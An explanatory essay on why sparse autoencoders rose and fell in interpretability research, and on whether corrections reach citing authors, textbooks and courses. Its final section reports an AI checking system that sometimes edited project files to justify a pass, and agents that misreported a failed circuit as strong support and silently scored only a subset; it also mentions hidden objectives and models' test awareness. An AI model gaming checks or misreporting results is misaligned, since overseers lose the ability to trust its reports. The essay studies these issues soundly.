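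## Why did sparse autoencoders gain and lose standing so quickly?

Models seem to spread facts and other things across overlapping sets of neurons, and for a while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like the best hope of separating them. Anthropic brought SAEs to wide attention in October 2023. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, had decided to shift its effort to other work.

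### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition lets features outnumber dimensions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and has to represent three features, whose directions point at equal angles around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only A is present, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives that feature's reading. The readings here are 2 for A and −1 for B and C, so a network that sets negative readings to zero gets the right answer. If A and B are both present with a strength of 2, the activation is (1, 1.74), and each reads as about 1, half its true strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out to (0, 0). So superposition works only if few features are present at once. Real activations have hundreds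 or thousands of numbers, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, since each neuron would take part in many features. But neurons can respond this way for other reasons, and SAE-like methods can find readable features even without superposition.

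### How to train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the separate features from the mixture. Researchers run a lot of text through a model, collect the activations from one place in it, and train a second network on them. This network's encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, which is often four to eight times as long as the activation. Its decoder *D* holds one direction per feature, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions multiplied by their strengths. In the original version, training minimises

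loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The directions all have length one, because otherwise training could shrink this term by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones a person would want. Suppose a model uses the first number of an activation for French text and the second for cooking, and a French recipe produces (3, 4). An SAE with one feature for French and one for cooking rebuilds this activation perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. A single "French recipe" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it perfectly, with a strength of 5 and a loss of 0.5. If the training text contains many French recipes, the SAE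 may well learn this third feature, and the French feature then stays off for French recipes.

Researchers call this absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word responds instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a related result for features that need several dimensions. Adding directions can lower this kind of loss even when the existing ones already reconstruct the feature exactly.

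The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strong its features are. In the example, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Later designs avoid this. A top-k SAE, for instance, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token.

### From a one-layer model to Claude

In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that SAE features in small language models were easier to interpret than neurons. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in the Anthropic paper's ratings, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. The two 2023 papers left open whether the models used these features and whether SAEs would work on a large model.

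In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They showed that changing the strength of some features changed what the model wrote, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. This was good evidence that those features affect behaviour, but it provided little evidence about the millions of others, and it didn't show that an SAE was the best way to find them.

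SAEs were also easy to do research on. Anyone with a new design could compare it with older ones by how many features it used per token and how well it reconstructed the activations, without deciding what the features were for. Google DeepMind released a large set of trained SAEs for its Gemma models, so people could study features without training their own.

Good reconstruction scores were hard to interpret, though. Suppose a model has a prediction error of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 if researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and to 2.4 if they substitute the SAE's reconstruction. By one common score, the SAE has "recovered" 95% of the difference, but a rise of 0.4 is large for a language model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum comment, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model predict about as well as one trained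 with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field didn't realise this. Nanda replied that it seemed true, though the conversion into computing power was difficult, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

A serious weakness was public, and Nanda had acknowledged it, while enthusiasm for SAEs was still high. But an imperfect reconstruction can still contain useful features, and few researchers had checked whether SAEs helped with a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

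### SAEs against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a check and published it as a set of informal notes in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

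The team expected SAEs to do well on this test. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few readable features seemed more likely to find the concept itself and keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs' reconstructions also lost some of the information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on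 the unfamiliar prompts, but only 0.002 lower on the familiar kind.

Smith and colleagues gave several possible reasons. The SAE might have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model might not have a single such concept, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't find one. They didn't think this result alone justified changing direction. But others had reported disappointing results around the same time when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer them and detect deception.

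Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested probes on many datasets under difficult conditions, such as very little data or mislabelled examples, where the SAEs' readable features seemed most likely to help. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but on average they did worse than logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, under every condition. Adding SAE probes to a collection of other methods didn't reliably improve the collection's performance.

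Kantamneni and Engels had published more hopeful results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs initially misled them several times, but the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative. They add, "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" They also note surprisingly few negative results in the literature, and say that the positive ones each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. This closely resembles the situation in Nissen and colleagues' model of unpublished negative results.

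Some evidence did favor SAEs. Smith and colleagues mention a study by Anthropic researchers in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology, because they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method didn't consistently beat a probe that could also draw on the whole prompt.

The two main negative results are less independent than they look. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both, and Kantamneni and Engels did their work in Nanda's MATS programme. The teams used different datasets, so a shared mistake is unlikely to fully explain both results, but they shared ideas about what counts as a fair test. They didn't want SAEs to fail, though, and Rajamanoharan had led the development of two of the improved SAE designs.

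### Good reconstructions, unreliable features

Losing to a probe shows only that SAE features are less useful for that job, not that they are wrong. Other work tests the features themselves. If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random starting point should find them too. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two such SAEs learn substantially different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same, although common features with a clear meaning are more stable. Readable features also don't prove that a model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues got them in 2025 from transformers with random weights. *Dead Salmons* describes this problem for interpretability methods in general.

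Three studies from 2026 compare how well SAEs rebuild activations with how reliable their features are:

- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true features, and counted how many of these the SAEs recovered.
- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of data and counted how many features closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.
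- Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features stayed active. They varied *k*, the number of features a top-k SAE can use for each token.

| Study | Reconstruction | Features |
|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | About 71% of the variation explained | Three of four designs recovered 7–9% of the true features |
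| Ghosh and colleagues, from 5 to 50 million tokens | Modest gap to the reference, shrinking to almost none | Close matches rose from 2% to 29% |
| Huang and colleagues, from *k* = 32 to *k* = 128 | Error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 | Chance that a rare feature survives rewording fell from about 65% to 50% |

In each study, SAEs with good reconstruction scores had poor or unstable features. In the last study, the change that improved reconstruction made rare features less reliable. This matters because researchers had spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction, and because one reason to train larger SAEs is to find rare features.

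The instability may be less serious than it appears. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that recur from one SAE to another. For example, one SAE might describe positions on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and southeast. None of their features match, but they describe the same map. Researchers who rely on the overall space would get consistent results, but a claim that the model contains a particular "northeast" feature would depend on which SAE they trained.

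### What SAEs are still good for

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset when the concept is already known. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. With an SAE, researchers can look through the active features and notice something unexpected. They have found signs this way that models represent whether they know about a person or place, and that models plan ahead.

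Smith and colleagues noticed a flaw in their dataset when one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts a probe responded to most strongly. Simple methods have also caught up on other tasks used to showcase SAEs. For example, SAEs helped researchers uncover a hidden objective in a specially trained model, but semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, also did well.

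A second defence is that newer methods build on SAEs. A cross-layer transcoder also breaks activations into sparse features, but it learns to reproduce what a model's MLP layers do to their input. Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. The method can match the model's activations on that prompt exactly, but only by copying the original attention patterns and adding a correction for whatever the features miss. Barez and colleagues report that without these steps, a version of an 18-layer model built from the features chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Researchers can use attribution graphs to form hypotheses about how a model reached an answer, but they need to test those hypotheses on the original model.

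Better training or design may also fix some of the faults. Huang and colleagues changed the training of top-k SAEs so that rare features were about nine percentage points more likely to survive rewording, with little loss elsewhere. Dalili and Mahdavi let each feature cover several dimensions, which reduced absorption but made reconstructions worse. Their design represented the ring formed by the names of the months in Mistral-7B as a single feature, whereas an ordinary SAE split it into many. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that it is very hard to tell which faults are fundamental and which are fixable.

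Anthropic still used SAEs in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, look for important active features, and monitor other transcripts for them. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many concern only grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In preliminary tests, an AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse than the usual features for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% correct compared with 95%.

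SAEs also have more competition than they did in 2024. To suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, Anthropic's team had the most success with a steering vector, a direction added to the activations, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind points out that SAEs did not beat this vector, despite years of work on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Like an SAE, it is meant to find things nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni, who had previously tested SAEs, helped develop it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus over the past year from breaking models down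 into interpretable components to work with nearer-term uses in safety.

By late 2026, most of the remaining support is for using SAEs to explore a model or dataset and generate hypotheses that other methods can test. Barez and colleagues suggest supervised methods for concepts researchers already have in mind. They also recommend describing SAE features as one approximate way to break down an activation, not as the model's true features.

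### Did evidence or a few large teams change people's minds?

The strongest claim about SAEs, that they find the features a model actually uses, didn't become entrenched. Only about 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and Google DeepMind's announcement, and some of the most damaging results came from people who had developed or promoted the method. Papers on SAEs have kept appearing, and in September 2026 Huang and colleagues still described them as "a central tool". But researchers can keep using SAEs without believing the original claim. Huang and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Dalili and Mahdavi all wrote about what goes wrong with SAEs.

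It's less clear why opinion changed when it did. In mid-2024, after Bushnaq's warning about reconstructions, Nanda still recommended SAEs as one of the field's most promising tools. Opinion may have changed in 2025 because failures on practical tasks were better evidence, or because a large team with many followers had acted on them. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. Their decision to give SAEs lower priority also depended on how much effort the field was putting into them and what else those people could be doing, which an experiment can't settle. Someone who heard only that DeepMind had given up on SAEs could easily mistake a decision about priorities for a finding.

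If researchers were responding to evidence, they should have stopped using SAEs mainly for the tasks on which SAEs lost, such as probing and steering, and kept using them for exploration. This shift should have begun with the first negative results and included groups with no connection to Nanda's team. If researchers were following large teams, use should have fallen for all purposes soon after the March 2025 announcement, mostly among people whom those teams employed or supervised, and papers should cite the announcement more than the experiments. Sorting SAE papers by month, purpose and authors' connections would do much to distinguish the two explanations. A simple count of papers would not, because it would combine studies that rely on SAEs with studies of their faults.

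Anthropic's continued use of SAEs fits the first explanation better. Its researchers kept using them for exploration for more than a year after Google DeepMind had shifted to other work, so one team's decision evidently didn't settle the matter for everyone. Published advice has also narrowed in line with the experimental results. Most likely, the evidence changed what researchers think SAEs are good for, while decisions by a few teams had more influence on how many people work on them. Many newcomers choose projects with a mentor, so when someone like Nanda changes his mind, dozens of people can switch topics before they have read the results themselves.

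Researchers could watch for the same thing in the reaction to Cammarata's October 2026 essay. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions the reason for having SAEs at all. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a vision model seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs, and *Zoom In* later used it to introduce superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination, and says it was the only such circuit they showed. On this view most neurons are readable without an SAE. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that most neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the share depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes.

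testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in a LessWrong response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but noted that nobody can tell whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished model designs. But Qwen3-32B is openly available, so other groups can repeat the audit. If researchers abandon SAEs for neurons before anyone outside Goodfire has repeated it, they will be relying more on Cammarata's reputation than on the evidence.

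## Do corrections reach the people who cite and teach a result?

Negative results on sparse autoencoders came largely from people who had worked on them, and the rest of the field learned of the results within months. Other corrections come from outsiders, years later, when a claim already has hundreds of citations. Researchers in medicine and psychology have measured what happens to citations after a refutation, but nobody seems to have done this in interpretability, apart from small samples like the seven papers on ROME.

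### Vitamin E and heart disease

In 1993 two large observational studies, one of men and one of women, reported that people who took vitamin E had about a 40% lower risk of heart attacks and similar events. A randomised trial in 1996 seemed to confirm this. In 2000 the HOPE trial found no benefit, and by late 2004 a review of the trials had concluded that high doses slightly raised the risk of death.

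For *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis read samples of the articles that cited the 1993 studies. In 1997, 77% of the relevant articles favoured vitamin E. The share fell to 57% in 2001 but was still 50% in 2005, five years after HOPE.

Tatsioni and colleagues emphasise how long belief in vitamin E lasted, but their data also show a large correction. They sampled a third of the citing articles from 1997, half of those from 2001 and all of those from 2005. Scaling up their counts gives roughly 123 favourable articles in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005. Some decline is normal as papers age, and citations to other articles from the same journal and year had fallen to 55% of their 1997 level by 2006. Ageing alone would have left about 68 favourable articles, more than twice the actual number. Most of the people who stopped believing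 in vitamin E apparently stopped citing the studies. Someone who looked up the 1993 papers in 2005 would still have found more supporters than critics among the recent citations, even though there were far fewer supporters than before.

Authors who also cited HOPE were much less likely to favour vitamin E, with odds about a twentieth of what they had been in 1997. They may have changed their minds because of the trial, or cited it because they already had doubts. Favourable articles were also more common in specialist journals than in general medical ones. The same thing happened with beta-carotene. An influential 1981 review had proposed it as protection against cancer, but trials in the mid-1990s found no benefit and some harm. A decade later, 62.5% of the articles citing the review were still favourable. All the citations came from specialist journals, and the favourable articles didn't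 consider the trials.

Authors can also cite a refutation without accepting it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it. So the number of papers that cite the critique of ROME, for example, would be a poor measure of how many researchers had given up the claim that one layer stores a fact.

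One exception is the fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 73% of the 1,153 works that cited the paper did so negatively, and only 8% affirmed it. But most citations had been negative since the paper first appeared, so the retraction can't explain much of the criticism.

### Failed replications in psychology

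The vitamin E trials tested a treatment in a new way, whereas large teams in psychology have repeated particular experiments. This makes it harder for the original authors to argue that the new study was about something else.

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) followed four such cases. The best known is ego depletion, the idea that people use up their self-control. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect, about two standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants at 23 sites and found almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations). Another case was facial feedback, the claim that a person's expression affects how they feel.

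Two other studies covered many more papers but counted citations without reading them. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, compared articles whose findings had replicated with those whose findings hadn't. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, looked only at papers that had failed to replicate and compared each one's citations with the number predicted from its earlier citation history.

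| Contradicted work | Citations afterwards | Citing articles that mention the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E, two studies (Tatsioni and colleagues) | Favourable share fell from 77% to 50% | 63% in 2005 |
| Ego depletion (Hardwicke and colleagues) | Favourable share fell from 79% to 77% | About 20% |
| Facial feedback (Hardwicke and colleagues) | Favourable share fell from 88% to 78% | 13%, rising to 41% |
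| 98 articles from 2008, some of which replicated (von Hippel) | 5–9% fewer after a failure than after a success | Under 3% |
| 228 papers that failed to replicate (Clark and colleagues) | 14% fewer than expected | Not counted |

Von Hippel's estimate didn't differ significantly from zero, but that isn't strong evidence that failed replications have no effect on citations. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method needs about 100 failed replications to detect the initial drop reliably, and von Hippel's 98 articles included some that replicated successfully. Clark and colleagues also found that the decline in citations grew with each year after the failure. But psychologists were becoming more sceptical of small experiments at the same time, so some of these papers might have lost citations even if nobody had tried to replicate them.

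A decline of 14% is small for a paper whose main finding failed to replicate. The last column of the table suggests why, since most citing authors didn't mention the new evidence. Von Hippel's figure may be very low partly because the replications were published as part of one huge project. Clark and colleagues point out that such projects draw attention to themselves but less to the individual papers they test. To mention the replication, anyone citing a 2008 article would have had to know that the project had tested it.

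Hardwicke and colleagues compared how often articles citing two earlier ego depletion studies also cited a later replication. The replicators couldn't easily use the 1998 procedure at many sites, so they adapted a computer task from a 2014 study. The 1998 paper had 1,974 citations and the 2014 study had 36. More than 88% of articles citing the 2014 study also cited the replication, compared with about 20% of those citing the 1998 paper. People who cite an obscure paper probably know the topic well, whereas some people who cite a classic just need a reference for a familiar idea. If interpretability works the same way, researchers who edit facts in models will know what is wrong with ROME long before someone who mentions it in an introduction.

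Authors can have good reasons to keep citing the original. Of 60 articles that cited both studies and still favoured the first, 31 defended it, usually by arguing that the replication had used different methods. Hardwicke and colleagues regard an open defence as healthy, even if the argument is wrong. They worry about the other 29, which gave no reason, and the larger number that never mentioned the replication.

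### Do unreliable papers get more citations?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three projects that had repeated experiments from psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that succeeded. The gap, about 16 citations a year, existed before anyone tried the replications and didn't change afterwards. After a replication failed, only 12% of new citations to the original paper acknowledged the failure.

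Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though they had no direct evidence of what the reviewers were thinking. Experts who bet on the replications were good at predicting which would fail, so at least some people in the field could recognise weak papers.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no such gap. One of Raff's objections is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. The papers averaged 438 citations, which implies a standard deviation of about 21, but the actual figure was about 710. Ignoring the extra variation makes chance differences look significant. However, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which are meant to allow for this, and that weakens the objection.

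The choice of papers probably matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and couldn't work out how the original study had arrived at 80. The likely explanation is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only the psychology papers on which experts had placed bets, as they state in their figure captions. The other two projects covered 18 and 21 papers, so the original analysis included 41 psychology papers and Raff's included 100. The gap may be real among the 80 papers but absent from the wider set. Raff's preferred model, which follows citations year by year and treats each field separately, showed no relationship in any of the three original fields and a positive one in medicine.

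In machine learning, Raff found that reproducible papers received more citations than papers that couldn't be reproduced. Unlike the psychology data, these data come from Raff's own attempts to reproduce papers, many chosen out of personal interest, and the titles are withheld. Raff didn't name the nearly 100 papers on the list because readers might take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible". The work still drew many emails, some of them heated.

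So almost nobody who cited those papers could have known that Raff had failed to reproduce them, and the result can't show that corrections reach anyone. More likely, people in machine learning cite methods they have managed to use. Papers with public code also had more citations. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports a similar pattern in that field, with an advantage of about 30% for 2013 to 2020.

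This is more encouraging for interpretability techniques than for interpretability findings. Someone who tries activation patching soon finds out whether the code works, but researchers elsewhere in NLP mostly cite findings as background. They can write that models store facts in their middle layers without ever trying to edit a fact themselves.

### A prison experiment in the textbooks

Students rarely choose what evidence they see, so a correction can reach them only through whoever writes their course. The best-studied example is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and concluded that the situation made the guards cruel. Critics say the volunteers may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted, partly because of how Zimbardo's team had briefed the guards.

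Griggs (2014), in *Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks*, checked 13 current textbooks. The news site PsyPost reports that 11 of them discussed the experiment. Five of those contained no criticism and the other six very little. Bartels (2015), in *The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks*, found much the same in a sample of 14. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, strengthened the case against the experiment with evidence from its archives and from interviews with 15 participants, and wrote that most textbook authors had ignored the earlier criticisms.

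Psychologists began criticising Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in 1964. Yet *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, by Griggs and Whitehead, describes a "Milgram-friendly" trend in textbooks that developed between the 1960s and the 1990s, with little or no discussion of the critics. Textbook authors had decades of new editions in which to mention the criticism, so printing schedules don't explain its absence.

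Stewart-Williams, in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, writes that many introductory textbooks still gloss over flaws in famous studies, including the prison experiment. According to PsyPost's *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, the researchers Brown and Ferguson asked 393 psychology professors in 2018 which topics textbooks cover badly. From the 34 replies, they picked out eleven common complaints, including the coverage of the prison experiment. Because so few replied, the list may mostly reflect professors who were already annoyed with their textbooks.

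Griggs suggested that authors may leave out the criticism because they lack space, don't know about it, or were convinced by Zimbardo's replies.

### Courses that anyone could change in a day

An online course can be corrected without a publisher or a new edition. But Nanda left his 2024 list up long after his views had changed, and ARENA adds exercises more readily than it removes them. Both could have made changes quickly, so they lacked time or a reason to look at old material again.

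Griggs's explanations apply to these courses to different degrees. A web page has unlimited space, but students have limited time, and reading a critique leaves less of it for newer work. Ignorance is less likely, because the people who write interpretability courses mostly work in the field or know people who do. Their ties to the field could make the last explanation more important. Unlike a textbook author, who may never have met Zimbardo, someone recommending interpretability papers may have written one of them and will know the best replies to its critics.

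Changes to online courses are also harder to trace than changes to textbooks, whose old editions stay in libraries where researchers can compare them. When a course author replaces a page, the earlier version often disappears, and nobody tells the people who learned from it. Someone who took BlueDot Impact's course in 2023 read ROME as a core text and has no particular reason to check the current syllabus, which no longer includes it. Sending out a dated list of changes would take little work, but no study seems to have tested whether former students would read it.

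### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want to make corrections more prominent. Journal editors can retract a paper or attach a correction to it. The big machine learning conferences have no such editors and leave it to authors to withdraw their own flawed papers, which authors almost never do. Critiques end up on social media or in small venues. One critique of a famous paper about adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. A well-known paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that some of the results weren't reproducible.

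Under the proposal, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would each review critiques separately, under their own standards, and link an accepted critique to the paper it concerns. The original authors could respond. Reviewers would reject quibbles and complaints about credit, and give more weight to critiques of influential work. NeurIPS similarly created a separate track for datasets, which researchers had previously had little incentive to publish.

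Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections:

- Important refutations already get into the main programme. They agree that some do, but say that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under attack, or have ties to it.
- A special track might encourage hostile or trivial submissions. They would rely on the review criteria and the right of reply to prevent this.
- A refutation can itself be wrong. They give a real example, in which critics of a defence against adversarial attacks found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

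The first objection is stronger in interpretability than in machine learning generally. Hase and colleagues published their challenge to ROME at NeurIPS, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* appeared at ICML, so researchers in this field can evidently publish criticism in good venues without a special track. They lack a way to show that criticism to people reading the original paper, so the links may be the most useful part of the proposal. The psychology results support this, since most authors who cited the classic ego depletion paper left out the replication, even though it was large and prominent.

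Other proposals also aim to make replications more visible. Von Hippel recommends requiring authors to cite replications alongside the original finding and having search engines rank replications higher. Hardwicke and colleagues note that Zotero, a program for managing references, already warns users when a paper in their library has been retracted, and they imagine a similar warning for replications. This warning would be harder to build because someone has to judge whether a later study tests the same claim. All these ideas are plausible, but none comes with a trial showing that it changes what people cite.

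When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote, no major machine learning conference had a refutations track. The closest things were efforts to encourage replication. ICLR 2018 had a reproducibility challenge, which grew into a separate conference, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites replications and gives them a certificate. These efforts focus on whether a result can be reproduced, but many disputes in interpretability are about what a reproduced result means. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced Jain and Wallace's scores on attention almost exactly, but disagreed with them about what the scores meant.

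### Can software check the papers?

Replication takes time that reviewers don't have. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system built to do some of this work for interpretability research. It runs a project's code, tries to repeat the results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings carry over to at least one new example or model. It marks each checklist item as pass or fail.

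They tried it on 30 projects. More than 90% failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the results. But humans had done the research in only ten of the projects. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which ten tried to replicate known results, such as induction heads, and ten studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The failure rates therefore reflect research by AI agents more than the published literature.

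The human projects were only slightly better on average, passing 79% of checks compared with 75–76% for the agents. They did do better on statistics, where six of the ten reported suitable measures of uncertainty for their main results and none of the agents' projects did.

"More than 90%" also sounds worse than it is. A project with a 79% chance of passing each of ten independent checks will fail at least one of them 91% of the time. Some of the checks are minor. A project can fail on reproducibility because it repeats a block of code, and human reviewers agreed with the system about such repetition only 30–40% of the time. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

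Other failures would matter to anyone relying on the work. One human project, on erasing concepts from a model, reported tests against attacks but included no code for them. Another had a notebook that wouldn't open. In an agent's project, the system detected that the agent had calculated a key score from only the first 20 examples without reporting this. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full data.

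Three of the paper's authors checked the projects using the same checklist, with one author per project, and agreed with the system more than 80% of the time. The system found 67 of the 87 problems they found, and 51 that they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the system could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report. In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it still tends to give a pass when the instructions are unclear.

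In one replication, the agent had to find the circuit for indirect objects, the task with Mary and John. Its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means it favoured the wrong name, but the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion from its training data. If so, agents could repeatedly appear to confirm a famous result because they had memorised it.

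The system took about an hour to check a human project, while a person took more than three. At that rate, someone could test every paper on Nanda's list that has public code in less than a week of computing time. This would catch missing files and scores that don't match. It would help less with the claims that have caused the most trouble. ROME was one of the ten human projects, but rerunning its code can't show whether the layer it edits is where the model stored the fact.
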